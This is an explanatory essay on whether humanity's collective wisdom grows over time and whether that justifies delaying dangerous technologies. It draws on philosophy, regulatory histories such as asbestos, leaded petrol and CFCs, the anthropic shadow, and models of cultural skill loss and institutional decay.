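# Whether humanity grows wiser over time, and what that means for delaying powerful technology

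## What it means for a civilisation to become wiser

Collective wisdom is a society's ability to know what matters, choose well among its options and act together on the choice. Philosophers have asked since at least the eighteenth century whether it grows over time. The question became practical in 1945, when the atomic bomb gave governments unprecedented destructive power, and biotechnology and artificial intelligence have raised it again. If later generations will be wiser than this one, that looks like a reason to leave the most dangerous inventions to them.

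In steps, the argument runs:

1. Technological power, meaning the size of the effects, good or bad, that people can produce with the technology they have, has outgrown collective wisdom.
2. Collective wisdom grows with time.
3. So a dangerous technology is safer if it comes later, because a wiser civilisation will receive it.

Step one is a reason to worry, but it justifies waiting only if step two also holds, because a civilisation no wiser in 2100 than it is today would meet the same technology with the same failings.

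The claim that humanity grows wiser over time is also empirical. It holds only if something happens in the meantime to make people wiser, such as learning from an accident, a treaty coming into force or schools improving, and such changes can fail to happen or be reversed. If a society regresses, meaning that it suffers a lasting loss of knowledge, institutional capacity, moral standards or cooperation, the later civilisation would be the worse one to trust with the technology.

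The philosopher David Thorstad presses this point in *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He complains that the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord, who both pin their hopes on growing wisdom, say little about what becoming wiser consists in, why anyone should expect a large increase, or how the increase would reduce the danger. Thorstad is criticising an ambitious version of the idea, the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk stays high for a limited period and then drops to a lasting low level if humanity survives. The argument for delay requires much less than lasting safety, since the later civilisation need only be wiser by enough to justify the wait.

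### Four parts of collective wisdom

Whether civilisation has become wiser is too coarse a question to check against any historical record, so it helps to divide wisdom into four parts. The first is knowledge and institutions, meaning what a society has found out and the universities, courts, agencies and archives that preserve and use those findings. The second is reasoning, or how well people and groups draw conclusions from what they know, including conclusions about dangers they have never faced. The third is moral views about whose interests count and which ends are worth pursuing. The fourth is cooperation, here mainly between states, meaning the ability to make agreements and to keep them when they would gain by breaking them.

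Knowledge and cooperation can move in opposite directions, as they did in the first years of the nuclear age. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, recounts how scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 out of concern about what their work would lead to. In 1946 the geneticist Hermann Muller received a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation can cause mutations. Knowledge of the danger was growing fast, and a new institution existed to spread it. But cooperation declined as the United States and the Soviet Union, allies until 1945, built rival arsenals. The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, which expresses its judgement of how near the world is to destroying itself as minutes to midnight, moved from seven minutes in 1947 to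 two in 1953, after both countries had set off thermonuclear weapons. Whether humanity grew wiser over those years therefore depends on which aspect of wisdom is meant.

### The history of the idea

The boldest statement of step two is in the Marquis de Condorcet's *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution and which was published in 1795, after he died in prison. He wrote that progress may be faster or slower but "can never be retrograde" so long as no upheaval in the solar system overturns life on earth. He knew that particular peoples had sunk back into ignorance or disappeared after being conquered, but his claim was about humanity as a whole. Nations pick up what other nations have learned, and he thought alphabetical writing had ensured that this would always continue. He also expected the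 parts of wisdom to rise together eventually, with liberty, virtue and respect for rights becoming inseparable from knowledge once enough nations had reached a certain level of it.

Condorcet presented all this as an inference from evidence. In the last chapter of *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which the historian Keith Michael Baker retranslated in 2004, he says a philosopher may forecast humanity's future from its past, provided that the forecast claims no more certainty than the number, consistency and precision of the observations support. He forecast the end of inequality between nations, growing equality within each nation, and the real betterment of humankind. Baker points out that the French word usually translated as "perfectibility" is closer to "betterment", and has less to do with reaching perfection than the English suggests.

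Immanuel Kant had been more guarded in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), published eleven years before the *Outlines*. He argued that reason develops fully only in the species, because a single life is too short and each generation must pass its share of enlightenment to the next. He thought conflict drives this development. People want company, but each also wants everything to go his own way, and the resulting rivalry develops their talents and eventually forces them to accept common laws. In his account, states go through the same process, as war, armaments and exhaustion push them towards a league of nations. Kant remarks that reason could have recommended this step at the outset "with far less sad experience".

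Kant also judged his own age separately on culture, civilisation and morality. He thought that art and science had made Europeans cultured and that their manners made them civilised, perhaps excessively so, but that they had a long way to go before they could call themselves moral. He found "something, but very little" in experience to show that history was heading where he hoped, and relied instead on the premise that nature does nothing without a purpose.

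Kant mentioned that human discord might one day annihilate civilisation. But until the second half of the twentieth century, Beard and Torres report, the only mechanism scientists agreed could cause human extinction was the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe slowly runs down. An eighteenth-century optimist could therefore treat slow progress as good enough.

In the early 1950s, Bertrand Russell observed in *Knowledge and Wisdom*, contrary to Condorcet, that his age far surpassed all others in knowledge but had not become correspondingly wiser. For Russell, wisdom required first a sense of proportion, the capacity to consider every important factor in a problem and give each its due weight. It also required an awareness of the ends of human life and a gradual release from "the tyranny of the here and now", by which he meant caring in due measure about what is distant in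 time or place. He warned that a physicist who studies the atom out of pure curiosity may give "powerful lunatics" the means of destroying the human race. Knowledge makes people better at getting what they want, so the more of it they have, the more it matters whether they want the right things. Russell thought education could teach wisdom, at least to some degree. In 1955 he joined Albert Einstein and others in a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to humanity.

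Sagan put this idea in its best-known form when he wrote that humanity had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He was one of five scientists who modelled "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. He imagined species on many planets discovering science and gaining, as humanity has, the power to alter their worlds. Some set limits on what they may do and survive, while others perish.

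In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord took up Sagan's line and pictured humanity as a single agent who has yet to reach adulthood. For Ord, growing up means acquiring "civilisational virtues", including prudence, patience, compassion, fairness and unity. A group can have a virtue that its members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person does not. Thorstad suggests, for example, that a state might become more patient by appointing a commissioner to speak for future generations, and that humanity might become more unified through trade and climate agreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a more modest hope in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks.

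The cosmologist Max Tegmark describes power and wisdom as being in a race. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) wrote that wisdom could once lag behind because people learned from their mistakes, developing fire alarms and extinguishers after they had fire, and seat belts and airbags after they had cars. He holds that this approach is inadequate for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or very capable AI, where the first serious mistake could be the last. Kant expected a league of nations to come about by learning from mistakes in this way, with reform following devastation, but Tegmark wants the reform to come first.

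### Wealth, intelligence and technical skill

A richer society may become safer without becoming wiser. Thorstad describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) in which each further rise in consumption adds less to people's lives, while the society has more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that allocates its resources optimally will then shift labour and research towards safety, even if its morals and judgement stay the same. This argument from growth could succeed even if the argument from wisdom fails, and vice versa.

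Intelligence, the ability to solve the problems one sets oneself, is not enough either, because intelligent people can still produce bad results as a group. Tegmark traces overfishing, deforestation and global warming to what game theorists call a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, although everyone would do better if all changed together. Each fishing crew may reason correctly about its own catch while the fish stock collapses. The crews lack a rule that binds all of them, and Tegmark counts the laws and economic systems that supply such rules as part of wisdom.

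The line between wisdom and technical skill is harder to draw, since both involve knowledge. Russell gives the example of medical research, which is so demanding that researchers have no time to consider its effects outside medicine. In his account, modern medicine cut infant mortality across the world and unintentionally caused food shortages in the poorest and most populous regions. The example is dated, but the point does not depend on it. Medical skill saved the children, but it would have taken wisdom to foresee the need for more food and arrange for it. The same discovery can also create both protection and danger. A method for deflecting asteroids would protect the earth, but it would also let someone steer an asteroid towards it.

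### Slowdowns, pauses and bans

Delaying a technology means deliberately making it arrive or come into use later. In a slowdown, work continues at a lower pace, so people live longer with each intermediate version and have more chance to learn from it. A fixed-length pause stops the work until a set date, after which it resumes whether or not anyone has become wiser. A conditional ban stops the work until stated conditions hold, such as a proven safety method or a treaty with inspections. This ties the end of the wait to an actual improvement, but somebody must judge whether the conditions hold, and they may never be met.

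Current proposals about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, differ along these lines. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that on many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, and they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. This is mostly a plan to wait for greater intelligence. A permanent ban that no condition could lift is renunciation rather than delay. The argument from growing wisdom does not support such a ban, because it implies that people should have the technology later, when they will handle it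 better.

### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom compares the danger of waiting to that faced by a patient with severe heart disease who puts off surgery. The patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. Similarly, a society's background risk is its chance per year of catastrophe while it stays in its present condition. A background risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty. Asteroids are the standard example, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, because a large one is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029.

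The operation carries a different kind of danger, which the patient faces once and which a longer wait does not in itself increase. Similarly, transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when a new technology is introduced. It can fall during a delay if something relevant improves, as when the patient waits for a more skilful surgeon. In the argument for delay, civilisation is the surgeon, and step two is the claim that civilisation is still becoming more skilful.

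Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence*, using the terms "state risk" and "step risk"; "transition risk" is Ord's term. The distinction applies well beyond AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the example of a geoengineering project that might permanently reduce the danger from climate change but could cause its own catastrophe if people botched the launch. How long to wait depends on how fast the transition risk falls compared with how fast background risk builds up in the meantime. *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on part of Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the background risk low relative to the transition risk for AI, which favours a later arrival.

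Changes in collective wisdom would affect both the background risk during a delay and the risk of the transition to the new technology. States that had become better at keeping agreements would be less likely to blunder into a nuclear war while they waited, and better placed to manage the technology when it came. If collective wisdom declined, the background risk would rise, and a less capable civilisation would have to manage the transition.

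## How to tell whether collective decisions have improved

Outcomes can improve even when collective decisions don't, just as a surgeon's results can improve because the hospital bought better equipment, the cases were milder, or the surgeon was lucky. Suppose ten governments each license a chemical that has a one in ten chance of poisoning a region. On average, one of the ten will have a region poisoned, though all ten took the same risk. Wealth also makes outcomes harder to compare, because the same mistake kills fewer people in a country that can afford to treat the sick and clean up the site.

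Leaded petrol disappeared partly for reasons unrelated to the harm it did. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that in 1970 General Motors announced it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Medical officers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed for a separate health standard because they feared lead would return if anyone found a substitute for platinum. In Europe, a British campaign over children's health coincided with German alarm about dying forests, which also led to calls for converters. Nigel Haigh, who contributed an account of European policy to the same history, attributes the timing to "pure chance". The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, an excellent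 outcome that was only partly due to concern for children.

John Snow's advice on cholera in London in 1854 was good because of the evidence he had and the harm that each possible mistake would have done. Snow, a physician, found that nearly all of 83 people who had died around Golden Square had drunk from the Broad Street pump, and the authorities took off its handle the day after he recommended it. The outbreak was already waning, so the later fall in deaths is weak evidence that removing the handle helped. Most of the relevant scientists rejected Snow's theory, and Robert Koch announced his discovery of the cholera bacterium only thirty years later. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, notes that removing the handle by mistake would have annoyed the residents, while leaving a contaminated pump in use would have killed more of them. Given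 that difference, removing the handle would have been a sound decision even if the pump had turned out to be clean.

### Outcome, process and capacity

An outcome measure records what happened, such as deaths, wars or the state of the ozone layer. People ultimately care about these outcomes, but they also depend on luck, wealth and how hard the problems are.

A process measure assesses how people decided, including whether they looked for evidence, considered alternatives and compared the consequences of being wrong in either direction. By that standard, the American decision on leaded petrol was poor from the start. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925 and intended to spend two or three days on alternatives to lead. It ended in under seven hours, and the participants didn't discuss any. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants,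 drivers and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It urged the Public Health Service to seek money for long-term studies, which the service never carried out. Anyone could have criticised this process in 1926, decades before researchers measured the damage. But a bad process can still score well on some process measures. Every major stakeholder attended the 1925 conference, so it would have scored well on a checklist about consultation.

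A capacity measure records what a society could do if it tried, for example how many inspectors and laboratories it has and what its regulators have the power to ban. But a society may not use the capacity it has. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules to control asbestos dust, along with medical surveillance and compensation, yet Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* reports only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

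### Response lag

Response lag, the time between a credible early warning of a harm and effective action against it, is a more direct measure of collective decisions. It also bears on whether to delay a dangerous technology, because ten extra years do little good if a society takes fifty to act on a warning.

The European Environment Agency collected much of the best-known material. For its 2001 report, it commissioned fourteen case studies and asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did or failed to do, what harm and expense followed, and what later decision-makers could learn. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added more cases, including Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol.

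The table below draws on both volumes and on *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021), which traces the history of CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The most recent case in the table is HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses and do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. "Warning" means the first public report of evidence that the substance does harm in the use concerned, or of a worked-out mechanism for that harm. "Effective action" means the first binding decision to end that use or cut it steeply.

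| Case | Warning | Effective action | Lag | Lag under another choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, United Kingdom | 1898: factory inspector Lucy Deane reports injuries from the dust | 1998: the government adopts a ban on all forms | 100 years | 33 years, if the dust rules of 1931 count |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925: the physiologist Yandell Henderson and others warn the Washington conference | 1973: the EPA orders a phased reduction | 48 years | 70 years, if only the complete phase-out of 1995 counts |
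| CFCs, worldwide | 1974: the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predict damage to the ozone layer | 1987: states sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 4 years, if the North American phase-out in most spray cans by 1978 counts |
| HFCs, worldwide | 1975: the climate scientist V. Ramanathan warns that CFCs, their chemical relatives, strongly warm the climate | 2016: the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol schedules a reduction | 41 years | At most 29 years, if the clock starts with commercial production of HFC-134a, after the Protocol |

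The first three lags look like steady improvement, but the fourth doesn't fit the pattern. The improvement also depends on how effective action is defined. If it means the first binding national restriction of any kind, asbestos took 33 years and leaded petrol 48, so the response got slower before it got faster. The 1931 asbestos rules did little, but excluding them as too weak is a judgement, and it lengthens the asbestos lag by 67 years. Some also dispute that a ban is the right end point. Murray (1990), in *Asbestos*, a chronology in the *British Journal of Industrial Medicine*, maintained that the material still had useful applications under proper control. On that view, the lag should end at the first well-enforced controls.

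The start dates are no more certain. A University of Leicester chronology, *Ozone and CFC's*, begins in 1970–71 with fears that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Starting there would add three or four years to the CFC lag. The lag for lead would be about nineteen centuries if it began with Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army who described lead's effect on the mind. The HFC row depends on treating a warning about one family of chemicals as a warning about another. Hindsight makes these choices harder because people will find a warning credible if they know it came true.

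The length of the lag matters because the harm continues in the meantime. By 1965, experts had accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year, but the Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 people. The expected total between 1969 and 2030 was 52,600 victims.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

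The CFC lag may be short mainly because the problem was easy. Cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and North America had eliminated nearly all of that use by 1978. Willi and colleagues argue that many other substitutions were feasible in the mid-1970s, and that the change, when it came, cost so little that few consumers noticed. Giving up one propellant takes no great wisdom when another works as well. Having few producers can also help, since a regulator can bargain with and inspect a few firms more easily than thousands.

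But neither condition guarantees speed. The Ethyl Corporation dominated the American supply of the lead additive for petrol, and there was a known alternative. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, had promoted alcohol blends in 1921, although he admitted that alcohol made from farm waste would be expensive. But General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had created Ethyl together, and Needleman and Gee think alcohol would have earned them much less. CFC producers, by contrast, could switch to similar but less harmful chemicals. The lag may depend less on whether a substitute exists than on whether existing producers can make money from it. General Motors sold Ethyl in 1962, eight years before it announced the catalytic converters.

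The time a harm takes to appear also matters. Cholera strikes within hours, whereas mesothelioma appears on average about forty years after first exposure. Gee and Greenberg describe a trap called the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers can measure the harm from a given level of dust, factories have usually become cleaner, so their owners can say that present conditions are safe, and nobody can prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Part of the asbestos lag is therefore due to biology. Snow published his first evidence on cholera in 1849, so his lag is five years, or one day if measured from his recommendation. Listing cholera first in the table therefore makes the Victorians look quicker than everyone who came after them.

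Some of those closest to the ozone case have warned against reading too much into it. After European ministers accepted a full phase-out in 1989, Joe Farman, who co-discovered the ozone hole, wrote that an end seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman regarded the threat as a test case for the world's will to act. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, calls the political process that followed Molina and Rowland's prediction "unprecedented and still unique", which makes its success weak evidence of a trend.

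A fair comparison would hold fixed the strength of the early evidence, the time before the harm appears, the cost of the substitute, who profits from the hazard and how many governments must agree. Comparing countries that face the same hazard holds many of these fixed. Germany and Britain both decided in 1971 to reduce the lead in petrol. Germany reached 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 in 1976, postponed it, and chose 0.15 only in 1981. Both had access to much the same science, but Britain had Europe's largest plant for making lead additives, which Haigh suggests may explain its slower pace. This comparison isolates the effect of politics fairly well, but it cannot show whether either country had become wiser since 1900, because that would require comparing pairs of similar hazards several decades apart.

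### Failures that leave no record

The agency chose hazards whose harm was already well established, and every case in the 2001 report is a "false negative", a hazard that governments had wrongly regarded as harmless. The editors also looked for false alarms. They invited industry representatives to suggest some and considered an American book that offered about 25, but found none they thought robust enough to include. The 2013 volume gave false alarms their own chapter. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described: Farman wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. They knew their subjects well, but a collection assembled this way cannot show what share of all warnings go unheeded.

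Unfinished cases can also make it look as if warnings now lead to action sooner. Suppose that half of all warnings have always taken ten years to produce action and the other half sixty. Every warning from 1900 has now produced action, after an average of 35 years. Of the warnings from 2000, only the ten-year half has produced action by 2026, so the average lag for completed cases is ten years. Lags seem to have fallen by more than two thirds even though they haven't changed.

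The record also leaves out the dead. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party after twenty or thirty years in the factory as evidence that the work was safe, but the people asbestos had killed were not there to be counted. In 1898, Deane had described the error of judging the danger by the survivors and asked for mortality statistics. The government inquiry of 1930 found asbestosis in 66% of those employed for twenty years or more, and even this figure probably understated the danger, because the inquiry examined only people still at work.

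An outsider could count the deaths in the factories, but nobody would be left to count them after a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculate how much this distorts estimates of natural dangers such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. The share of today's observers who will find the catastrophe in their past is then PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

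Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption that only one population in ten survives. About 500 planets will have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 will still have people afterwards. Of the 550 planets with people left to keep records, only 50, or about 9%, will have an eruption in their history. Anyone who estimated the danger from those records would put it at 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. If nine populations in ten survived, the factor would be only about 1.06. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so "Anthropic Shadow" advises placing no confidence in estimates from the historical record for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

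The bias has limits, as Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge, because independent evidence can remove it. Astronomers can search for asteroids directly, and what they find does not depend on whether past asteroids hit the earth. A more basic objection is that the toy model takes the level of danger as given, whereas people who do not know how dangerous their world is might treat survival as evidence. If we add 1,000 planets on which eruptions never happen, a clean record turns up on 1,000 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones, so it favours safety by two to one. A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that nobody could have observed their own extinction, so having survived should not count as evidence. If we therefore compare only survivors, 100% of those on safe planets and 91% of those on dangerous ones have a clean record, so the record is almost no evidence of safety. Probability theorists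 disagree about which way to count. Either way, survival is at most evidence about how dangerous the world was, and does not show whether people handled the danger well.

### Tests for a claimed trend

Anyone who claims that collective decisions have improved should fix the measure before looking at the results. In 1982 the British government set the level of lead in blood that called for action at 25 micrograms per decilitre, after a survey had found that the vast majority of people were already below it. American health officials moved the other way, lowering their threshold for children from 60 in the 1960s to 10 by the early 1990s. A count of children over the official limit could therefore have risen while every child's blood was getting cleaner. (For moral views, people also disagree about what would count as better.)

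The series must also be long enough. Three different numbers in random order will be descending one time in six, so lags of 100, 48 and 13 years would be unremarkable even if the cases were comparable. Because some lags last a century, researchers need warnings from many decades and enough time to follow up each one.

The problems being compared must be of similar difficulty. Spray cans are a poor match for asbestos. The synthetic fibres that replaced asbestos would be a better one, because some of them are also long, thin and durable enough to lodge in the lungs. Britain's Health and Safety Executive predicted in 1979 that such fibres were likely to cause cancer, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer later confirmed this for some of them.

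Finally, someone has to count the failures, including warnings that nobody has acted on yet and disasters that a society narrowly avoided. The count should also include false alarms, since a government could shorten its lags simply by acting on every rumour. The reports of the British factory inspectors would be a good place to start. Deane's report for 1898 named four dusty occupations as dangerous, and a fair study would follow up the other three as well as asbestos.

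## How societies gain and lose knowledge and institutional capacity

Much practical knowledge passes from person to person rather than through the alphabetical writing that Condorcet thought had made human knowledge safe. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for skills that build up over generations as people copy one another and occasionally improve on what they copied, until nobody could have invented the whole alone. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven different tools, four of which had no other use. A small mistake in straightening the wood could ruin the arrow. A skill like this survives only if each generation's improvements make up for its copying errors.

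### A model of skill and numbers

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this balance for a single skill, such as making nets. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse, because watching an expert reveals only part of what the expert knows, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The curve peaks below the expert's level by α, the copying loss. The parameter β measures how widely the results spread.

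Average skill then changes from one generation to the next by

−α + β(ε + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, ln N is its natural logarithm and ε is a constant of about 0.577. The formula combines a gain and a loss. Among N people whose skills follow a Gumbel distribution, the best person can be expected to stand β ln N above the average, so copying that person is a gain of β ln N. The learners' most common result falls short of the expert by α, but the long tail pulls their average up by βε, so they lose α − βε on average. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the formula.

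The change is zero when the number of learners equals

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

With more than N* learners the skill improves, and with fewer it decays. N* is about 1,670 for a hard skill with α/β = 8 and about 230 for an easier one with α/β = 6. Each one-point increase in the ratio multiplies N* by about 2.7. The number of learners matters because few are lucky enough to surpass the expert. When the ratio is 8, only about one in 3,000 does, so a generation of 4,000 learners has a 74% chance of producing at least one, while a generation of 800 has a 24% chance.

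When the number of learners falls, a society can therefore lose hard skills, such as building boats, while easy ones, such as making stone scrapers, keep improving. Suppose β is 1 and the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 800. A skill with α = 8 goes from gaining 0.87 points per generation to losing 0.74. A skill with α = 6 still gains 1.26 points, down from 2.87.

### The dispute over Tasmania

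Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People probably walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while the Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools then vanished, though stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich starts with an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. Excluding children and allowing for a division of labour between the sexes leaves about 1,000 learners for a given craft, or 800 without the elderly.

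Several archaeologists have argued instead that the Tasmanians gave up tools and foods that were not worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich responds by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and has similar winds and vegetation. Its people hunted much the same kinds of animal, but with bows, nets and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

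In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the facts of the Tasmanian case. They maintain that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians demonstrably stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards the Tasmanians still wove baskets and mined ochre, which take more skill. Vaesen and colleagues also describe Tasmanian boats as seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull.

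The Tasmanians may never have had many of the things on Henrich's list. It is doubtful that they even fished, because the fish bones in the older layers may have come from seals' stomachs. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if a coastal people had never learned to fish. That is a reasonable point about slow progress, but fishing is an example of regression only if the Tasmanians once knew how to fish and lost the skill.

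The mechanism is also in dispute, because it depends on learners seeking out the most skilled person. In simulations that Vaesen and colleagues report, the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy the most common practice or their own parents, and field studies suggest that parents do much of the teaching in small societies. Henrich had already calculated that if learners copy the most skilled person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold population, N*, stays the same. However, his equation holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the same derivation gives N* = exp((α/β − ε)/p). When half of all learning comes from parents, the threshold for the hard skill then rises from 1,670 to about 2.8 million, more people than any isolated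 island of foragers could have.

Most comparisons between societies do not show the predicted link between larger populations and more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Two found the link, one among ten groups in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies, and six did not. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) object in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the relevant number is how many people share information, not the size of one group. A simulation in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) supports them, because a group of 200 in contact with larger neighbours could have the tools of a much larger isolated group. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, because researchers could attribute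 almost any failed prediction to unmeasured contact.

Experiments have not settled the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which the size and connectedness of groups affected how much skill they built up. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive "generations" of volunteers made paper planes, and the smaller populations improved their planes most. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), some theoretical work suggests that how a population is organised matters more than its size.

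Societies do lose skills, whichever model is right. The settlers of the Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century their descendants had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. They still had the materials for canoes and almost certainly still needed boats. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost the skill of canoe-building, but some had begun to recover it by the mid-nineteenth century. Henrich concedes that these reports are too limited to favour any particular explanation.

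### Complexity on a single scale

Institutions also accumulate, and historians can trace them over a much longer period than most skills. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues used Seshat, a databank they built from historical and archaeological evidence. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralised societies had appeared early, one where they had appeared late and one in between. For each area, they listed the polities (independent political units) that held it at 100-year intervals from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900, which gave 414 polities. Research assistants, guided by specialists, coded 51 variables for these polities, and the team combined the variables into nine characteristics, such as population, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and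 money.

All nine characteristics tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of variables that captures the most variation between cases. One combination captured 77% of the variation. The team also tried to predict each characteristic in one region from the pattern in all the others. This worked very well for North America and poorly for Southeast Asia and Oceania, which together supplied only nine polities to the test. About 3,700 of the 21,000 data points were missing, so the team filled the gaps with plausible values and repeated the analysis with different ones.

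Scores generally rose over the whole period, but with long flat stretches, sudden jumps and some steep falls. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the rise works partly like a ratchet, because a polity that shrinks can keep its writing and coinage and so regain its size more easily. The scale may make growth look smoother than it was. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) analysed 271 past societies with an improved version of the data and found two clearly separate types.

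Seshat's scores for social complexity measure capacity, not wisdom, and a society may use its capacity badly or not at all. Seshat records whether a kingdom had professional judges, for example, but not whether they were honest. An empire that starts a ruinous war loses points only if it shrinks or its institutions break down. Turchin and colleagues say plainly that more complex societies are not necessarily better. They also think the trend fits the hypothesis that competition between groups, especially war, drove the growth of complex societies. If so, some of the institutions Seshat records spread because they helped people win wars.

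Even in technology, the evidence that complexity steadily increases is weaker than many people assume. In *Complexity and technological evolution*, Vaesen and Houkes (2017) found too little credible evidence either way, because the few available datasets are unrepresentative and some show no increase.

### How institutions decay

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that complexity brings diminishing returns. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, all of which require labour and resources. The first additions bring benefits far greater than the resources they use, but later ones use more and achieve less. Eventually a society needs so much to maintain what it has that it keeps little in reserve for an invasion or a run of bad harvests, and some of its people may do better by breaking away. In Tainter's account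 of Rome, plunder from each conquest helped to pay for the next. When profitable conquests ran out, emperors had to fund defence by raising taxes and debasing the coinage. The weakness of the theory is that the returns on a whole society's complexity are hard to measure, so researchers may infer that they had fallen from the fact that the society collapsed.

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that interest groups accumulate for as long as a society remains stable, and gradually make it slower to adapt. A small industry that gains a great deal from a favourable rule can easily organise to defend it, while the millions who each lose a little cannot. The makers of leaded petrol fit this description. Olson thought the build-up of such groups helped explain why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had broken up many old organisations,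 grew faster than Britain after 1945. But both countries were also rebuilding from ruins, which produces fast growth anyway. If Olson was right, a long and peaceful delay would weaken the institutions that people hoped to improve.

Under both theories, decay takes time, so older states should be more fragile. Scheffer and colleagues looked for this effect in 324 premodern states spanning five millennia (*The vulnerability of aging states*, 2023). Using survival analysis, they compared the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had lasted that long. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by comparison, roughly doubles every six or seven years.

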